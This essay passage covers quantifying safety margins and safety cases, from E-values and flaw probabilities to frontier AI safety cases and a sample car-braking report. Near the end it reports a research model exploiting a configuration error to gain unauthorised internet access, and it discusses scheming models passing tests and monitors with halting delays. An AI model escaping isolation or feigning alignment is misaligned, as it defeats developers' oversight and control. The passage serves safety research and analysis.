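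Even a correct E-value needs to be compared with the strength of known causes. A study of a dangerous complication of pregnancy, *Association between the serum uric acid-to-creatinine ratio index and the risk of preeclampsia in advanced maternal age pregnant women*, calls its result "moderately robust" because its E-value is 1.73. But 1.73 is reassuring only if a cause that strong is unlikely to have escaped measurement, which can't be judged from the E-value alone. A study of traditional Chinese medicine, *Intervention–analog association between traditional Chinese medicine syndrome load and lipid/C-reactive protein biomarkers*, did better by comparing its E-values with the strength of the causes it had measured. If the strongest of those multiplied the risk by 1.5, an unmeasured cause of strength 3.41 would be far stronger than any cause the researchers knew about.

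Developers of safety guarantees can print each tolerance next to the largest recorded error of that kind. Readers could then see, for example, that a 12 per cent tolerance in a car's braking is inadequate on ice, which can reduce braking by more than 80 per cent.

### The chance that the argument is flawed

Like an E-value, ĥ does not indicate how likely the damaging error is. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that anyone who assesses a catastrophic risk has to estimate this. When an expert calculates that a catastrophe has a probability of one in a billion, the figure applies only if the expert's argument is sound. Let p be the calculated risk, q the chance that the argument is flawed, and r the risk if it is. Then

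total risk = (1 − q)p + qr.

In their example, p is 10⁻⁹ and both q and r are 10⁻³, so the total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the calculated risk. The table varies these numbers.

| Calculated risk p | Chance of a flaw q | Risk given a flaw r | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻¹² | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
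| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻¹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

Making a flaw in the assumptions a hundred times less likely reduces the total risk nearly a hundredfold, while making the calculated risk a thousand times smaller barely changes it. Developers who have proved a bound of 10⁻⁹ should therefore put their remaining effort into the assumptions.

A flaw rate of one in a thousand is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, even though a patient's life may depend on the calculation. Physicists have nevertheless quoted risks far smaller than 10⁻⁹. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that one put the probability of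 a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. If the reasoning had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the total risk could be that low only if the risk given a flaw were below about 10⁻³⁷.

Ord and colleagues accept that, for ordinary risks, a flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower than calculated as higher. But when the calculated risk is close to zero, the true risk can't be much lower.

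A safety argument can contain errors of theory, model or calculation. For a car that must keep a safe gap from the one ahead, the laws of motion are the theory, the assumed braking limits and level road are the model, and the calculation derives the gap from both. A machine-checked proof mainly guards against errors in the calculation. Suppose the chance of an error is 1 in 10,000 for the theory, 1 in 100 for the model and 1 in 1,000 for the calculation. The chance of at least one error is then 1.11 per cent, and a perfect proof reduces it only to 1.01 per cent.

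A second, independent argument helps more, for the same reason that a second, independent world model does. But two proofs that use the same world model are not independent, even if their methods are very different.

### Reporting a tolerance and a probability together

Ben-Haim deliberately leaves numbers like q and r out of his theory, because using them would require more knowledge than an info-gap model assumes. Ord and colleagues concede that nobody is likely to have accurate values for q and r. In their example, the total risk rises tenfold if the chance of a flaw is one in a hundred instead of the assumed figure, and no experiment can settle which figure is right.

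*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues for using rough probabilities anyway. The engineers who warned against the space shuttle *Challenger*'s fatal launch had no large statistical trials to rely on either. Doing nothing is also an option, so people have to choose using imprecise and contested estimates.

This is the stronger position when someone has to decide whether to deploy a system. A company that deploys a system because it tolerates errors of 75 per cent has judged that larger errors are rare enough. If the report leaves out the probability of larger errors, the company has still made that judgement, but nobody else can check it. Ben-Haim is right, however, that a guess should not be mixed into the calculation of ĥ, because readers could then no longer separate it from what the developers proved.

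Developers can include both by calculating how large the chance of a flaw could be before the total risk exceeds the permitted limit L. Setting the total equal to L and solving for q gives

largest tolerable q = (L − p) / (r − p).

As with ĥ, this is a margin divided by a sensitivity. If L is 10⁻⁵, p is 10⁻⁹ and r is 10⁻³, the design can tolerate up to about a 1 per cent chance of a flaw. If r could be 0.1, it can tolerate only a chance of about 1 in 10,000. The formula doesn't require an estimate of how likely a flaw is, so a separate entry can give one, with the estimator's name and reasons.

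Only errors beyond the tolerance and failures of yes-or-no assumptions should count as flaws, because the design already allows for smaller errors. With controller B in the warehouse, the collision probability is at most 0.01 as long as the braking distance is wrong by no more than 75 per cent. If the regulator permits a total collision probability of 0.02, and we cautiously assume that every larger error causes a collision, the probability of an error above 75 per cent can be at most about 0.010.

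Other points on the robustness curve give alternatives. For errors up to 50 per cent, B's collision probability is at most 0.008, so it would also be enough to show that errors above 50 per cent have a probability of at most 1.2 per cent. A reader with good data on moderate errors but none on extreme ones could use this alternative, but only if the developers had published the curve.

### Safety cases

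All of this can go in a safety case, a document that many industries, including aviation and nuclear power, already use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a report that argues step by step, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) draws on this industrial history to rethink safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models.

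Developers start the argument with a main claim, such as "this car will not hit the car in front", and divide it into smaller claims until each rests on evidence, such as a proof or a brake test. They list assumptions next to the claims that depend on them. A reason to doubt a claim is called a defeater. For example, "the road may be icy" is a defeater for a claim about braking, and the developers must either answer it or record it as unresolved.

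Two recent works show how this applies to AI. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) argues that a case should cover the whole system and its social setting, not only the model, and that the effort should be in proportion to the risk. A warehouse robot would therefore need a much shorter report than an AI system that runs a power grid. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) considers an AI agent that learns to be honest by arguing against another AI in front of a judge. The case rests on these claims:

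- The agent has become good at the debate game.
- An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
- The agent will not become much less honest during deployment.
- The deployment can tolerate some errors.

The last claim is about tolerance and needs numbers. If the agent gives one dishonest answer in 1,000 and the deployment can withstand one in 100, the agent's rate of dishonest answers could rise tenfold before causing harm. If a single dishonest answer could be catastrophic, "mostly honest" would not be enough.

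Confidence also falls as an argument depends on more claims. If the developers are 95 per cent confident in each of four claims and need all four to be true, they can conclude, without further information, only that the whole argument holds with at least 80 per cent probability. To be 95 per cent confident in the whole argument, they would need to be nearly 99 per cent confident in each claim.

### Confidence in safety cases for advanced AI

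In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025) tried to quantify confidence in an argument that a model cannot help with cyberattacks. They used Assurance 2.0, a stricter version of the safety-case method. Quantifying confidence proved hard, but the attempt exposed ways to improve the case. To make the estimates easier to reproduce, they replaced the usual expert panel with language models that followed the Delphi method, a structured procedure for collecting and revising expert judgements. However, language models with similar training may share the same misjudgement. Barrett, Fox and Krook also proposed a way to decide which defeaters to investigate first, which may be more useful than a precise figure for the whole case.

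*AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short* illustrates how much evidence high confidence requires. Suppose that favourable results have reduced the probability that a model is scheming (pretending to share its developers' aims) to 3 per cent, which is already optimistic. To reduce it to 0.25 per cent, the developers would need further evidence 13 times as likely if the model is not scheming as if it is. Many tests don't provide evidence this strong, because a model that is good at pretending will pass them too.

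The people who write a safety case may want it to succeed. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?* observes that writing one forces researchers to spell out their assumptions and consider failures too rare to appear in tests, but that being told to argue for safety invites motivated reasoning. It quotes the researcher Joshua Clymer, who expects most of the benefit to come from clearer thinking. A sensible precaution is to pay an outsider to look for defeaters. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) adds that a case can address the wrong risks, handle the right ones inadequately, or fail to communicate its claims to the public.

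OpenAI has taken steps towards safety cases. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards from training to public release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, models and their safeguards must now pass one safety review before moving from research to employee use and another before public release.

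An incident in September shows why a safety case should include monitors and lapse conditions. OpenAI trains its research models without live internet access, which is a yes-or-no assumption. A research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access, so the claim that it was isolated lapsed. Monitors detected the access, and OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop a job, and output from its most capable research models also stops if the halting system becomes unavailable. The delay is worth reporting because an agent that takes ten actions a second could take 350 in that time.

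Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, doubts that the method carries over to advanced AI. Long explains that an engineer first draws a boundary between the system and its environment, then argues that the system is safe under specified conditions, called its operational design domain, and usually only when people use it as intended. Long argues that anyone who tries this with a highly capable AI system immediately runs into unsolved scientific problems in agent foundations, the theory of what agents are and how they pursue goals.

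The boundary is harder to draw around an AI agent than around a car if the agent can write new programs, rent servers and instruct other agents, because it can then change what belongs to the system after the engineers finish their analysis. Developers could make the boundary a yes-or-no assumption ("the agent runs only on these machines") and monitor whether it holds. That would be enough for a tightly confined agent, but an agent whose usefulness depends on acting widely would break the assumption in normal use.

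Westover (2026) makes a more practical objection in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, which criticises a policy requiring a company to halt development if outside auditors find its safety case unconvincing. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. The auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements under strong pressure to let development continue, and companies could continue dangerous development with the auditors' approval. A safety case about deployment would also leave out other dangers, such as the theft of a company's methods.

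A fixed list of reporting items is only a partial answer. Auditors can check objectively whether each assumption has an owner, a tolerance and a monitor. For a dangerous model, many of those entries would be blank or marked "unknown". Those gaps are useful to know about, but the list can't make a regulator act on them.

### A sample report for the 120-metre gap

The tolerances in this sample come from the car-following example. The evidence, owners, monitors, risk estimates and dates are fictional.

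| Assumption | Evidence | Owner | Tolerated error alone | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This car brakes at 4 m/s² or more | Track tests on a dry road | Brake engineer | 12% | Wheel-slip sensor, but only once the car brakes |
| This car responds within 1 second | Timing logs | Software lead | 36% | Timer on every cycle |
| The car in front brakes at 8 m/s² or less | Driving-school rule of thumb | Safety manager | 44% | None |
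| This car accelerates at 2 m/s² or less while responding | Limit in the software | Software lead | 99% | Accelerometer |

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Both cars are travelling at 30 m/s on a straight, level, dry motorway, at least 120 metres apart. If the car in front brakes to a stop, this car stops without touching it. |
| Distance measure | Percentage of the assumed value, in the harmful direction. We have no record of typical errors for the car in front. |
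| Joint tolerance | 7.2% for both braking rates and the response time; 4.6% if the acceleration and the measured gap can also be wrong |
| Robustness curve | With equal errors in both braking rates and the response time: no contact up to 7.2%, impact at no more than 5 m/s up to 8.6%, impact at no more than 10 m/s up to 12.8% |
| Yes-or-no assumptions | No vehicle cuts in. Only its brakes slow the car in front. The installed program is the one we analysed. |
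| Beyond the tolerance | By calculation only: the gap is 0.3 metres too short on a 6% downgrade, and this car hits the one in front at 3.5 m/s if that car brakes at 12 m/s². Not examined: trailers and motorcycles. |
| Chance of a larger error | The limit is one collision in 1,000 emergency stops. If every error beyond the joint tolerance, and every failed yes-or-no assumption, causes a collision, these must occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 stops. The safety manager's rough estimate is 1 in 200, so the car needs further protection before release. About 3,000 recorded stops without such a failure would support the limit. |
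| The claim lapses | On wet, icy, sloping or curved roads; above 30 m/s, or if this car is faster than the one in front; after any change to the brakes, tyres or software; and on 1 December 2027 |
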